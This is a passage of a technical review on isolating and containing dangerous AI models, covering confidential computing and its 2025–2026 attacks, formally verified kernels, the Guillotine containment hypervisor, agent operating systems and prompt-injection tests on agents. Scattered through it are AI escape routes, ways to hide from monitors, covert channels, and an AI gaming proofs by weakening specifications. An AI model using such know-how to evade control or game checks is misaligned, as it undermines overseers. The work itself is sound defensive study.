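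Encryption alone would let a hostile hypervisor tamper with data it can't read. Suppose the guest keeps a list of cancelled passwords. The hypervisor could save the encrypted page, wait until the guest added another password, and put the old page back. The guest would decrypt the page correctly and accept the password it had just cancelled. SEV-SNP prevents this with a table that records which guest owns each page of physical memory and where the guest expects to find it. The processor checks the table on every relevant access, so the hypervisor can't write to the guest's pages or swap them without detection.

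The secure processor also measures the guest at launch, using a hash chain over each page's contents, address and permissions. If the owner signs the expected measurement in advance, an altered guest will not start. Intel's TDX and Arm's CCA are corresponding designs that differ mostly in names and firmware details.

A model also needs protection on the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the GPU starts in a protected mode and the hardware encrypts its links to the processor and to other GPUs. The GPU releases the keys for these links only after both the virtual machine and the GPU pass attestation. If a GPU lacks these features, the operator can attach it to the processor's environment, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this isn't fully secure because the data then travels to the GPU unencrypted.

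*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports that the encrypted link slowed a Llama model with 8 billion parameters by less than 7 per cent and one with 70 billion hardly at all. The larger model probably slowed less because larger models do more calculation for each byte that crosses the link.

The provider can still stop the guest. The AI company Cohere's *Security Model* lists this among the risks that remain for its customers, along with side channels and traffic patterns. The ability to stop the guest is an advantage for containment, because the host can switch off a model even when the model runs in hardware the host can't read.

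### When the operator can't see inside either

The same hardware also hides an intruder from the operator. On an ordinary virtual machine, the operator can pause the guest and read its memory from the hypervisor without interference from malware inside the guest. A TEE blocks this inspection. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list disabling breakpoints, traces and counters as one of a TEE's basic properties, and *00SEVen* (Schwarz and Rossow, 2024) calls the protection a "double-edged sword".

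An attacker who takes over the kernel of a protected model host can start a process that copies the weights, then remove that process from the kernel's list. The hypervisor can read the host's memory only in encrypted form, and a security program inside the guest gets its process list from the kernel, which returns the false one. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, therefore treats monitoring as something designers have to plan for when they put AI systems in such environments.

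Schwarz and Rossow's solution places an inspector inside the protected virtual machine but out of its kernel's reach. SEV-SNP divides a guest into four privilege levels, each with its own permissions for every page of memory. The inspector runs at the highest level and the guest's operating system at a lower one. The owner first uses attestation to check that the inspector is genuine, then connects to it over an encrypted channel. The inspector can pause the operating system, read its memory and registers, and send the results to the owner. The cloud provider carries the messages but can't read them. In the example, the owner would search the guest's memory directly and find the hidden process.

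The hypervisor still decides when each level runs. A dishonest provider could delay an inspection and warn the intruder, who would have time to restore the original list. Schwarz and Rossow exclude such cooperation from their threat model.

*RealmEye* (Qu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to inspect protected virtual machines on Arm's CCA, which has no privilege levels inside a guest. The inspector runs in the trusted monitor that manages all protected virtual machines on the server. The monitor can choose when to scan, and the hypervisor can't distinguish a scan from ordinary operation. On a simulator of Arm's hardware, RealmEye detected a real piece of malware that hid processes and altered the kernel's table of system calls. However, the design adds code to the monitor, where a flaw could expose every protected guest on the machine. The paper leaves attacks on the monitor out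 of scope.

An AI company can also build the monitoring into the software it attests. The program that runs the model can send an encrypted copy of each request and answer to a separate reviewing system, and outsiders can use the measurement to verify that this function is present. The function would have to run at a higher privilege level than the guest's kernel, like Schwarz and Rossow's inspector, to survive a takeover of that kernel. The design matters most if a company follows the strictest advice on weights and denies access even to its own staff, who could then inspect the model only through functions approved before launch.

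### What a valid report leaves open

Attestation identifies software but doesn't show whether it is secure. Asad and colleagues emphasise that hardware will correctly measure an image with a backdoor, and that a guest with a flawed kernel is as easy to attack as any other Linux system. The measurement is also taken at launch, so it doesn't change if someone takes over the guest later.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* recommends comparing weights with a signed record. Since a server usually loads the weights after launch, the loading program has to hash them and include the result in a later report. This report can show that the model in use is the one that evaluators tested, which matters if a company might substitute another, but not that the tests were adequate. A model that learned to deceive its evaluators has the same hash in use as it did in testing, and a model can follow hostile instructions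 in a web page without any change to its weights or its host.

The evidence also depends on the list of approved measurements and on the manufacturer, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes. If an operator forgets to remove a version with a known flaw from the list, machines running that version will still pass.

### Attacks on trusted execution environments in 2025 and 2026

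Researchers published three physical attacks on these environments in autumn 2025 and an attack that needs only software in 2026.

| Attack | Affected products | Access required | Vendors' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon servers with DDR4 memory | Special hardware attached to the memory | Intel: outside the protection it offers |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Special hardware attached to the memory | Intel and AMD: out of scope |
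| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 memory; Nvidia's GPU attestation indirectly | Special hardware attached to the memory, and control of the kernel | Intel and AMD: out of scope, no fix planned |
| Extraction of a root secret (2026) | AMD EPYC Milan processors | Software only | A patch closed the first flaw in the chain |

SGX, Intel's older design, protects a single program. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the Battering RAM attack affects all DDR4 systems that use such protection in public clouds. SecurityWeek reported that no software or firmware update can fix the problem, and that Intel recommended physical protection and an extra encryption feature available on some Xeon processors.

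TEE.fail was more serious because it works on DDR5 memory, which newer servers use. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 as affected, and repeats that such attacks are out of scope. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attack is cheap and takes three minutes. Nvidia's GPU protection relies on the processor's environment to verify it, so the researchers could break GPU attestation too. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue mitigations.

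*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) traces the TEE.fail and Battering RAM attacks to the way current processors encrypt memory, which only new hardware can change. Intel's SGX for consumer computers resisted this kind of attack, but Intel discontinued it, partly because of its effect on performance. Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracts the root secret from which an EPYC Milan processor derives its signing keys. Asad and colleagues explain that anyone with this secret can forge a report for any firmware version. A verifier that requires updated firmware would accept the forgery. The attack exploited flaws in this generation's firmware and hardware controls and did not break the method of deriving the keys.

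The physical attacks matter even to a company with a well-guarded data centre, because a stolen signing key works anywhere. An attacker could buy a server of the right type, extract its key at home and produce reports that appear to come from genuine, unaltered hardware. A key service that checks only for genuine hardware might then send the attacker the key that decrypts the weights. The attacker would still need a copy of the encrypted weights, but companies often store that copy with less protection because they rely on the encryption.

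Sakurai's remedy is to prove who manages the machine as well as what it runs. The organisation signs a certificate for the unique identifier of each of its processors, and the verifier accepts a report only if the identifier in it matches one of these certificates. The extra check took about five milliseconds in tests on Intel machines. Intel and AMD have comparable schemes, but Intel's covers only its own processors, and AMD's is mainly for cloud providers that have registered with AMD.

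A certificate of this kind is least useful when the machine's owner is the likely thief. NVIDIA has published a design for running proprietary models on customers' own machines while the developer keeps control, and those customers can open the servers. In a company's own data centre, its staff and contractors can open the servers. Sakurai does not cover attackers with physical access to certified machines, and makes the organisation responsible for stopping them.

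## Can the isolating layer be proved correct?

Attestation can show that a host is running the kernel its operator chose, but that kernel may still have a flaw that lets a guest escape. Testing can find such flaws but can't show that none are left, as Anderson complained of penetration exercises in 1972. A mathematical proof covers every possible input. Writing one requires stating exactly what the kernel should do, and the result depends on that statement and on assumptions about the hardware.

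### What a proof involves

A proof that a kernel is correct needs a specification, which describes the permitted behaviour mathematically, and an implementation, which is the code. The proof shows that the specification allows everything the code can do. A separate program checks each step.

Take a toy kernel that enforces one rule: no process writes to memory it holds no access capability for. The specification keeps a set of pairs, caps, in which (p, a) means that process p may write to page a. When p asks to write to a, the specification changes page a if the pair is in the set, and otherwise changes nothing. The rule then follows almost immediately:

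if page a changes during a request by p, then (p, a) is in caps

Suppose a programmer writes this kernel in C for 32 pages, numbered 0 to 31, and stores each process's capabilities as the bits of one 32-bit number. To check a request for page n, the code shifts the number right by n places and reads the last bit. The programmer forgets to reject page numbers above 31. On an x86 processor, a 32-bit shift by 35 places has the same effect as a shift by 3, so a process with a capability for page 3 can also write to page 35, which might belong to the kernel. Testing all 32 valid pages would not reveal the bug.

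The proof would fail. It relates each state s of the code to a state σ of the specification, here by requiring that the bits match the set caps. Whenever the code can move from s to s′, the specification must be able to move from σ to some σ′ that matches s′. No such σ′ exists when the code changes page 35, because the specification doesn't allow that change. Once the programmer adds the missing check, every step of the code has a match in the specification. Computer scientists call this relationship refinement, and it ensures that the rule proved about the specification also holds for the code.

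### The seL4 proof

Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, presented what they believed was the first proof of correctness for a complete, general-purpose kernel. seL4 is a microkernel, so it keeps only a few functions at full privilege, mainly memory mappings, threads, messages and access capabilities. Device drivers and file systems run as ordinary processes. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly, whereas Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, says mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines.

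The team described the kernel's behaviour at three levels of detail. In the abstract specification, the scheduler may pick any thread that is ready to run. The executable specification, which the team generated from a prototype, defines how the scheduler chooses, by priority and in turn. The C code does the same with fast data structures. One proof connects the first two levels, and another connects the second to the C code. Both proofs allow for any behaviour by user programs, so the result covers malicious programs.

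The proof came to about 200,000 lines, or 23 for every line of C. It took about 20 person-years, of which 9 went into tools and methods that other projects could reuse. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. Klein and colleagues estimated that proving a second, similar kernel correct would take 6 person-years.

In the first of the two proofs, 80 per cent of the effort went into invariants, which are facts that must stay true whatever the kernel does, such as that two kernel objects never overlap in memory. Changes that break invariants can take much more work to prove. A new system call that combined existing ones took a day to write and less than a week to prove. Adding a single-use access capability changed under 5 per cent of the code, but it broke so many invariants that the new proof took about a person-year.

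Before the main work on the C proof began, student projects and work on a second processor had revealed 16 defects. The proof revealed another 144. Many of these were typing errors or misreadings of the specification, but many could have crashed the kernel or created a security hole.

*A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) compares this method with model checking, which explores a program's possible states automatically, and with programming languages that rule out certain errors. Both alternatives take less work but usually prove less. For example, a memory-safe language can stop a program from reading past the end of a list, but it can't ensure that the kernel consults the right list of permissions.

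### Later proofs and where they apply

The 2009 proof showed that the code followed its specification, but not that the specification was secure. Later proofs covered integrity, which means that an application can't modify data without authorisation, and confidentiality, which is harder to prove. RISC-V International explains that preventing read access isn't enough to stop secrets from leaking. The confidentiality proof therefore has to show that one application's secrets don't affect what another can observe, unless the operator has allowed information to flow between them.

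A compiler could still introduce an error when it translates correct C code. For some processors, automatic tools now prove that the compiled program behaves as the C code specifies, so nobody has to trust the compiler. Heiser says the proofs total well over a million lines.

Each proof applies to a particular configuration. The table draws on the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* and later announcements, and on *The seL4 verification project* by Trustworthy Systems, the group that created seL4.

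| Processor and configuration | C code follows specification | Integrity | Confidentiality | Compiled program follows C code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Proved | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| 32-bit Arm with virtual machines | Proved | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| 64-bit Arm with virtual machines | Proved | Proved | Proved in 2026 | Not listed |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Proved | Proved | Proved | Proved |
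| 64-bit RISC-V, real-time version | Proved in 2026 | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| 64-bit x86 without virtual machines | Proved | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

All of these proofs assume that the kernel runs on one processor core. This assumption suits the drones and cars that use seL4 much better than it suits AI servers, which have dozens of cores. Many AI servers also use x86 processors, for which seL4's support for virtual machines is unverified. An operator could still use seL4 to run agents in virtual machines on such a server, but would be relying largely on code that the proofs don't cover.

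That code has had serious flaws. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes one in the x86 support for 64-bit virtual machines, where a malicious guest and a malicious virtual machine monitor acting together could have run their own code with the kernel's privileges. The release fixed it. By contrast, the Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports that nobody has found a departure from the specification in the verified code in over 15 years of testing and use. The Foundation promotes seL4, but the code and proofs have been public since 2014, so anyone could have looked for a counterexample.

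### CertiKOS and several cores

With several cores, one core can change data while another is using it. Locks prevent this, but the proof then has to cover every order in which the cores might act. Klein and colleagues avoided the problem by using one core and letting devices interrupt the kernel only at a few chosen points.

In 2016, a group at Yale presented CertiKOS, a kernel that runs on several cores, and proved that its roughly 6,500 lines of C and x86 assembly were correct. The kernel uses fine-grained locking, in which each lock protects a small piece of data so that the cores seldom wait for one another. The group divided the kernel into many layers. Once they had proved that a lock worked, they could use its specification instead of its code in proofs about the layers above.

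CertiKOS shows that proofs can cover a kernel running on several cores. seL4 has more extensive security proofs and has been used more. Heiser, who helped create seL4, says that all other verified kernels rely on access lists, which leave them open to the "confused deputy" problem. Suppose a backup service can write to any file, and an agent asks it to save a backup over the system's password file. With an access list, the kernel checks the service's rights and allows the write. In seL4, the agent would have to hand over its own access capability for the file, which it doesn't have. The same design helps against prompt injection, but only if the agent has few capabilities to misuse.

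### What stays outside the proof

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what remains unproved.

- **Hardware and assembly code.** The processor must work as its formal model predicts. The proofs also take about 340 lines of Arm assembly on trust, including the code that manages caches and the processor's stored address translations.
- **Boot code.** The proofs begin when the kernel is already in memory in a correct initial state. About 1,200 lines of start-up code come before that.
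- **Devices.** The proofs assume that no device overwrites memory by itself. An IOMMU can prevent this, but no verified configuration includes one. A model host depends on GPUs that constantly read and write memory, so this gap matters a great deal there.
- **Timing.** The confidentiality proof covers storage channels inside the kernel but not timing channels.

Isolation also depends on correct configuration. If an operator gives two guests write access to each other's memory, the kernel will correctly let them write to it. A verified start-up program can set up access capabilities to match a written description, but somebody still has to write the right description. Klein and colleagues considered the cynical view that a proof only shows that the code has the same bugs as the specification. They answered that the specification is a third as long as the code and much easier to reason about.

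These assumptions can fail in practice. Release 16.0.0 fixed a possible crash during cache maintenance on 32-bit Arm, and a fault in switching between programs that could change one register's value. Both bugs affected verified configurations. They didn't invalidate the proofs, which had assumed that this code was correct.

### Time protection

Timing is the hardest of these gaps to close because ordinary memory protection does not address it. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) describes two programs that share a cache. When the first program uses some memory, it can push the second program's data out of the cache. That data then takes longer to load, and the second program can infer from the delay which part of memory the first one used.

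Time protection aims to stop guests from leaking information through timing by dividing shared hardware between them or clearing it at each switch. Clearing can take longer when the previous guest has changed a lot of data, so the delay could itself reveal information to the next guest. To prevent this, the kernel always waits for the longest time clearing could take before it starts the next guest. If clearing takes between 5 and 30 microseconds, for example, the kernel always waits 30.

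A proof that timing channels are closed can show that everything which might affect an instruction's timing is either private to one guest or back in a fixed state when the next guest starts. It doesn't have to predict how long any instruction takes. But the kernel can only reset shared parts of the processor if the hardware lets it. Sison (2026) describes tests by Ge, one of the developers of time protection, on x86 and Arm processors. The processors had no instruction for clearing many of their internal parts, and some had no way to switch those parts off, so some timing channels were impossible to close.

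Researchers have now described these hardware requirements formally and are adding them to seL4's proofs. In the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), Sison reports that a new approach has removed the main reason the work kept breaking existing proofs. The proof isn't finished. His group has also built one-way communication between guests for a RISC-V system, designed so that information can't leak back to the sender through the receiver's timing. That could suit a log server, which should accept records from an agent without revealing what it does with them.

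### The case for provably safe systems

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want to use formal proof for far more than kernels. They argue that an AGI's computations endanger people only by leading to harmful actions, and that formal rules can limit which actions are possible. Even an AI that nobody understands could be required to prove that each action it recommends satisfies the rules. They call this the only path that guarantees safe, controlled AGI, and expect AI to make the proofs increasingly routine.

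A host can use proofs to vet code from an untrusted AI because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. If the AI writes a network driver and supplies a proof that the driver accesses only its own memory, a small program can check that proof, whatever the AI's motives. To plant a flaw, the AI would then have to find one that the specification permits.

One objection is that the necessary specifications don't exist. "Page" and "write" have exact meanings in a computer, but nobody has a formal definition of harm to people. *On Controllability of AI*, which predates Tegmark and Omohundro's paper, quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that anyone could prove that an AGI would keep to its goals in the real world and adds that a revision of physics could make such a proof irrelevant.

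A host avoids the problem of defining harm, but its specification still has to describe real hardware. In the summit abstracts, engineers at the company Galois report verifying a network driver against a model of the device that they reconstructed from its datasheet. Another speaker, Liam Murphy, warns that datasheets are often wrong or incomplete, so his group derives the specification from the design files of an open-source chip. This works well where the design is public, but makers of AI accelerators generally don't publish theirs. Even a perfect design wouldn't rule out physical faults such as Rowhammer.

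The seL4 Foundation replies that a proof lets people examine and test a short list of assumptions instead of many thousands of lines of code. This seems right for a host, and release 16.0.0 supports it, since the faults that reached verified configurations were in areas already on the list. The argument is much less convincing for Tegmark and Omohundro's wider proposal, because the list would have to include a model of society.

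Scale is the other main objection. Heiser says verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size. For a specification 1,000 times as large as seL4's, the 11 person-years spent specifically on seL4 would become 11 million. Dividing the system into 1,000 independent modules would reduce this to 11,000, but Heiser calls that kind of estimate highly optimistic because the connections between modules also need specifications.

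Designers can avoid proving most of the system correct by using a small verified kernel to isolate the rest. Heiser's group also keeps the other parts small. Its driver for one network controller has 569 lines, compared with 4,775 in Linux, and early trials suggest that automatic tools can verify components of this size. But Anjana Rajan, a keynote speaker at the summit, points out that the whole system can remain unpredictable even if every component behaves exactly as proved. The agent in the earlier example could copy a customer's address into a public bug report even if the kernel had no flaws.

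Martin Dehnel-Wild of Kry10, which sells a system built on seL4, sets a lower standard than Tegmark and Omohundro do. He thinks security means making attacks so expensive that attackers go elsewhere. This works against thieves, who have other targets, but it may work less well against a contained AI, which has only one host to escape from.

### What AI has changed so far

The hope that proofs will take less work depends on AI systems that can write them. seL4 is a demanding test because its proofs are long and depend on thousands of earlier results. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) gives an example of a seL4 theorem that language models failed to prove, even after several rounds of error messages from the proof checker. The paper proposes a specially trained model that suggests one step at a time and a conventional program that repairs faulty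 ones. One theorem is weak evidence about what AI can do, particularly as newer models have appeared since the paper came out in March 2026.

That month, Heiser still described the method behind most of seL4's proofs as labour-intensive and mostly manual. An AI could save the most time by finding and proving invariants. The first seL4 proof took 8 person-years, and an AI that did all the work on invariants would have saved about 6.4 of them.

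An invalid proof from an AI does little harm because the checker rejects it, but a valid proof of the wrong statement would pass. Isabelle, the proof assistant used for seL4, also lets users write "sorry" in place of a missing proof and treat the theorem as proved. The seL4 team removed its last "sorry" on 29 July 2009. A program can search for that word, but it can't detect a weakened specification. An AI rewarded for completed proofs would have a reason to weaken the specification, much as a coding agent may edit the tests it is supposed to pass, so people still need to read it.

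For version 17.0.0, seL4's developers audited the unverified parts of the kernel and fixed a number of problems, some of them relevant to security. In the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, they thank Anthropic for reporting several of these, but they don't say whether an AI model found them.

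## What would a host designed for a dangerous AI look like?

Computer scientists developed most of the mechanisms described so far for computers that people share, and AI companies have adapted them. Mickens and colleagues asked what a computer would need if it hosted only a model that might cause a catastrophe. Their design, Guillotine, presented at a 2025 workshop on operating systems, has four layers: a special processor, a small hypervisor, physical switches that can cut the machine off, and a law that requires companies to use the other three.

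In Mickens and colleagues' threat model, the attacker is a trained model in deployment, which might escape by accident or on purpose. They worry in particular that it might study its sandbox to find a way out, or rewrite itself to become more intelligent.

### Separate cores and locked memory

An ordinary hypervisor and its guest can run on the same processor cores, so the guest may learn about the hypervisor through side channels. Guillotine runs the model's software on dedicated model cores and the hypervisor on dedicated hypervisor cores. Each kind has its own caches and memory chips, and no wiring leads from a model core to the hypervisor's memory.

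Wiring from the hypervisor cores to the model cores lets a hypervisor core pause a model core, read and change its registers and memory, run it one instruction at a time, clear leftover data from its internal parts, or switch it off. The hypervisor core can also set a watchpoint, which raises an alert when the model accesses a particular memory location.

After start-up, the hypervisor locks the model cores' memory map so that the model can't alter its program or add new instructions. The hypervisor locks its own memory in the same way. Apple already protects its kernels with a similar technique, and Mickens and colleagues expect the extra hardware to be cheap.

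The hypervisor can be simpler than usual because it doesn't have to share cores among competing guests or imitate hardware for them. Mickens and colleagues want its developers to prove it correct, as seL4's developers did for their kernel. If one of the hypervisor's internal checks fails, the machine goes offline.

Before administrators load a model, their control console uses attestation to confirm that the machine has genuine Guillotine chips and the right hypervisor. Tamper-resistant casings protect the chips. Inspectors check them regularly and also look for added hardware, because a model might persuade a technician to install some.

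### How a request reaches a device

A model core can't operate any device directly. It has ports, each of which is a capability to access one device, such as a network card, a disk or a GPU. For example, a model answering a medical question might use its port for the network card to request an article from a database on another server.

1. The model's software writes its request into a region of memory that both kinds of core can reach. Writing to the port's address there interrupts a hypervisor core. The hardware limits the rate of these interrupts, so the model can't paralyse the hypervisor with a flood of them.
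2. The hypervisor core records the request and decides whether it is reasonable. It can also pass the request to a misbehaviour detector.
3. If the request is acceptable, the hypervisor opens an encrypted connection to the database server. It presents a certificate, signed by an AI regulator, which warns the server that a potentially dangerous model is at the other end.
4. The hypervisor receives the article, which the detector can also examine, puts it in the shared memory and interrupts the model core.

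In the second step, the hypervisor would have to copy the request before checking it, as Sandlock does, or the model could change the request after the check.

A Guillotine hypervisor refuses connections from other Guillotine hypervisors, so that models can't work together on improving themselves. But two models could still communicate indirectly by leaving messages on any website that both are allowed to use.

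### From an alarm to disconnection

Guillotine has six isolation levels.

| Level | What happens to the model | What it takes to undo |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Standard | It uses its ports under the normal rules | Nothing |
| 2. Probation | The hypervisor restricts its inputs or outputs, or records more of them | A vote |
| 3. Severed | It loses all its ports, but its cores keep their power so that the hypervisor can examine it | A vote |
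| 4. Offline | All cores lose power, and switches physically disconnect the network and power cables | A vote and reconnection |
| 5. Decapitation | As level 4, but the switches damage the cables | A vote and new cables |
| 6. Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the cores, cables and cooling | Impossible |

If the detector finds something unexpected in the model's memory, it sends an alarm to the control console, which has its own wiring to the hypervisor cores. The console orders level 3, and the hypervisor closes the ports and pauses the model. Administrators can then read the model's memory, or let the model run with simulated devices to see what it tries to do. If they conclude that it was trying to escape, they vote for level 4 and the console triggers the switches. The hypervisor can tighten isolation without a vote but can never relax it.

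Relaxing isolation takes votes from five of the seven administrators, and tightening it takes three. A model that won over four administrators still couldn't get its isolation relaxed, and the other three could tighten it. If the model won over a fifth, it could get its isolation relaxed, and the remaining two wouldn't have enough votes to tighten it again. The disadvantage is that three mistaken or malicious administrators can shut down the service. Mickens and colleagues don't set a higher threshold for the last two levels, so the same three could apparently have the data centre destroyed.

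The hypervisor cores and the console also exchange a regular heartbeat signal. If either side stops receiving it, the machine goes to level 4, so cutting the control cable disconnects the model instead of freeing it. However, the heartbeat wouldn't reveal an intruder who had taken over the hypervisor and kept sending it.

Physical cut-offs are valuable because an unplugged network cable carries nothing, however badly the software has failed. But they can't recall a copy of the weights or a script that has already left the machine. Destroying the hardware adds little to disconnecting it unless the operator fears that somebody will reconnect it. If the stored weights are encrypted, destroying every copy of the key would be almost as effective.

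### Making such hosts compulsory

Companies are not obliged to use a safer host once one has been designed. Schneier (2025), in *Regulating AI Behavior with a Hypervisor*, saw Guillotine's basic idea as a response to AI safety policies that lack robust technical enforcement. Mickens and colleagues want the law to specify how to build such hypervisors and to require them for models that pose systemic risk, a category in the EU's AI Act. They say the Act lets the European Commission request a model's documentation and source code, which inspectors could use to check whether the model was written for Guillotine.

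Under the proposal, a regulator's computer could also request an attestation report from a running model, and inspectors could visit to examine the casings and cut-off switches, much as they do under nuclear weapons treaties. To offset the cost, a "safe harbor" clause would reduce the liability of a company that followed the rules but still caused harm.

Attestation would work for a machine the regulator knows about, but it can't show that the company has no second copy of the model on an ordinary server. To find one, inspectors would have to account for all the company's computing hardware. A safe harbour also makes sense only if the required host works, and nobody has shown that this one does.

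### Objections to Guillotine

Guillotine is a proposal, with no chip, prototype or measurements. The design depends on cores that have no path to the hypervisor's memory, and Mickens and colleagues say that it needs different support in the chip from what current virtualisation offers. *Governed MCP* (2026), which presents a rival design, is therefore wrong to describe Guillotine as running on existing processors, with custom chips to follow later. *Governed MCP* more credibly judges a hypervisor's boundary to be much harder to break than that of its own design, which relies on a compiler to confine the agent's code.

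GPUs do most of the computation in inference, and Guillotine treats them as devices behind ports. During inference, the weights and intermediate results are in the GPU's own memory, which a model core's locked memory map doesn't cover. Mickens and colleagues say the hypervisor could inspect and alter every step of the model's calculation. To do that, it would have to relay the GPU's commands and fetch its intermediate results. Edera's *Rethinking AI Hypervisors for Modern ML Workloads*, an undated response from a company that sells hypervisors, warns that this could create a serious bottleneck.

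A rough calculation supports the warning. Suppose a model writes 50 tokens (fragments of words) a second, and each token takes ten GPU commands in each of the model's 80 layers, for a total of 40,000 commands a second. *Airlock* reports that a signal between two virtual machines and its reply take about 10 microseconds. At that rate, relaying the commands would take 0.4 seconds of every second, even without inspecting them. Sending commands in large batches would be faster, but the hypervisor would see less of what happened between batches.

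The detector is a bigger gap, because it belongs to the trusted base but Mickens and colleagues don't specify how it works. They suggest that it could screen prompts and answers, or look for dangerous patterns in the model's internal activity. They also say that the best methods depend on the model, and Edera objects that a general containment system shouldn't need new monitoring for every kind of AI. False alarms would be a problem too. If a service handles ten million requests a day and the detector wrongly flags one in a million, it raises ten false alarms a day. Operators would probably respond to most alarms with probation, so a real escape attempt would get the same mild response until somebody recognised it.

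It is also unclear which computer Guillotine suits. On a model host, engineers write the inference program that the processor executes, and the model outputs text, so it could probe the processor only through a flaw in that program. In a tool sandbox, the guest runs code of its own choosing, so separate cores would be more useful there. But the locked memory would stop a coding agent from compiling and running a program, which is often its job. Guillotine's threat model also leaves out training, when software has to change the weights constantly and agents may already be running commands.

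Edera objects more broadly that a model which writes convincing emails can do harm without escaping. This is right, and output screening is the only part of Guillotine that addresses it. Edera is less fair when it says the design assumes a powerful AI will inevitably try to escape, since Mickens and colleagues also consider accidents. Edera also compares the physical measures to science fiction, which may be true of burning down a data centre, but disconnecting a cable is ordinary engineering. A reader of Schneier's post compared Guillotine to a blowout preventer, the valve that seals an oil well when pressure gets out of control.

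### Removing files and sockets

Guillotine restricts how a guest reaches devices. Other designs would change what an agent can ask the operating system for. *AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to organise a project's experimental results and write a summary. On an ordinary system, the agent's process can often also open other files, connect to other machines and start programs. An attacker who takes over the agent can use these powers together to do something the user never requested.

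In AgenticOS, the agent would have none of them. Twelve familiar calls, including those that open a file, create a network socket or start a program, don't exist for it. It asks for a specific effect instead, such as fetching a document from a named site or sending a message to a named person. The summary would go through these steps:

1. Before the agent starts, it submits a manifest. This lists the documents it will read, where it will write, which sites it needs and which actions a person must approve.
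2. A builder program checks the agent's code against the manifest and creates a "capsule" that contains only the declared functions. If the manifest doesn't mention the network, the capsule contains no network functions.
3. The agent asks to read one of the results. A policy layer checks the request against the manifest and the agent's access capabilities, attaches a label to the data that records its source, and logs the request.
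4. The agent asks to save the summary. The policy layer checks whether data with those labels may go to that destination.
5. A gateway carries out the approved action. It holds all passwords and handles all network protocols, so the agent never has either.

A minimal kernel underneath keeps capsules apart and accepts no calls from them. An attacker inside a capsule therefore can't exploit a flaw in an ordinary system call and has to find a mistake in the policy layer, the builder, the gateway or the minimal kernel's isolation. Zhao and colleagues concede that the policy layer is more complex than the kernel and suggest splitting that layer into isolated parts.

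The labels address a problem that ordinary permissions don't. In the earlier example of the private error log and public bug tracker, AgenticOS could block the post or ask a person to approve it. But if the agent's job is to report those errors, a person would have to approve nearly every report.

Zhao and colleagues say that the permitted actions must never combine into general computing power, but their list of actions seems to break this rule. One action applies a patch to a project and another runs the project's tests. An agent that can do both can write any program, call it a test and have the system run it. The tests would therefore need to run in a conventional sandbox, such as a microVM, and for coding agents the design would depend on that sandbox.

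Covert channels also remain. An agent that can choose among eight equally good summaries can send three bits through its choice. Zhao and colleagues propose padding messages to fixed sizes and sending them at fixed times, but this wouldn't affect that channel. They also propose fixed templates for sensitive work.

The design would have major drawbacks, because existing programs would have to be modified to run in a capsule and each request would pass through several layers. Zhao and colleagues call AgenticOS a "conceptual architecture" and report no implementation.

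Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, propose keeping the ordinary kernel and adding a layer above it, because they argue that an ordinary kernel can't detect prompt injection. The layer would track who authorised a task, where each piece of text came from and what the agent may remember, and would use the kernel to enforce its decisions. They list an architecture, a security analysis and a comparison with other systems as their contributions, but no measurements.

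### Tests of existing agents

Existing agents already do much of an operating system's work. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) examined five widely used agents and found that nearly all could use files and the network, keep memory between sessions and load extensions. It points out that a rule such as "stay in this folder" may be written into the agent's code or only into the model's instructions, and that security depends on which.

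Pirch and colleagues tested how well such rules hold by running 16 attacks on four agents. Each agent ran in a virtual machine that they reset before every run. A monitor in the Linux kernel recorded what happened, so they didn't have to rely on the agent's account. They counted an attack as successful if it worked in any of three attempts.

| Agent | Main design aim | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks that failed | Not applicable |
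|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Many features | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| IronClaw | Security | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Nanobot | Little code | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| NemoClaw | OpenClaw inside a sandbox | 11 | 5 | 0 |

Five of the attacks targeted protected parts of the agent or its host, such as stored passwords. All five worked against OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default, but only one worked against IronClaw, one against NemoClaw and none against Nanobot. Ordinary sandboxing was therefore fairly effective against simple attacks. All four agents leaked one user's data to another and could be made to message strangers. A kernel can't easily prevent either failure, because the same process serves every user and has permission to send messages.

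These results come from an open-weight model, Qwen 3.5. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, only 5 of the 16 attacks on OpenClaw succeeded, because the model often refused. Switching models made much less difference to IronClaw, where 6 attacks succeeded instead of 7. Pirch and colleagues didn't tune most of the attacks to each model, so the refusals may not stop a more determined attacker.

They recommend giving each tool only the text it needs, fixing the list of tools in advance, and writing logs that the agent can't alter. They tested the agents' existing defences but not these recommendations. Locked memory, which keeps a processor from executing data, has no good equivalent for language models so far, because a model receives data and instructions as the same kind of text and can't reliably separate them.

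### Designs that developers have built

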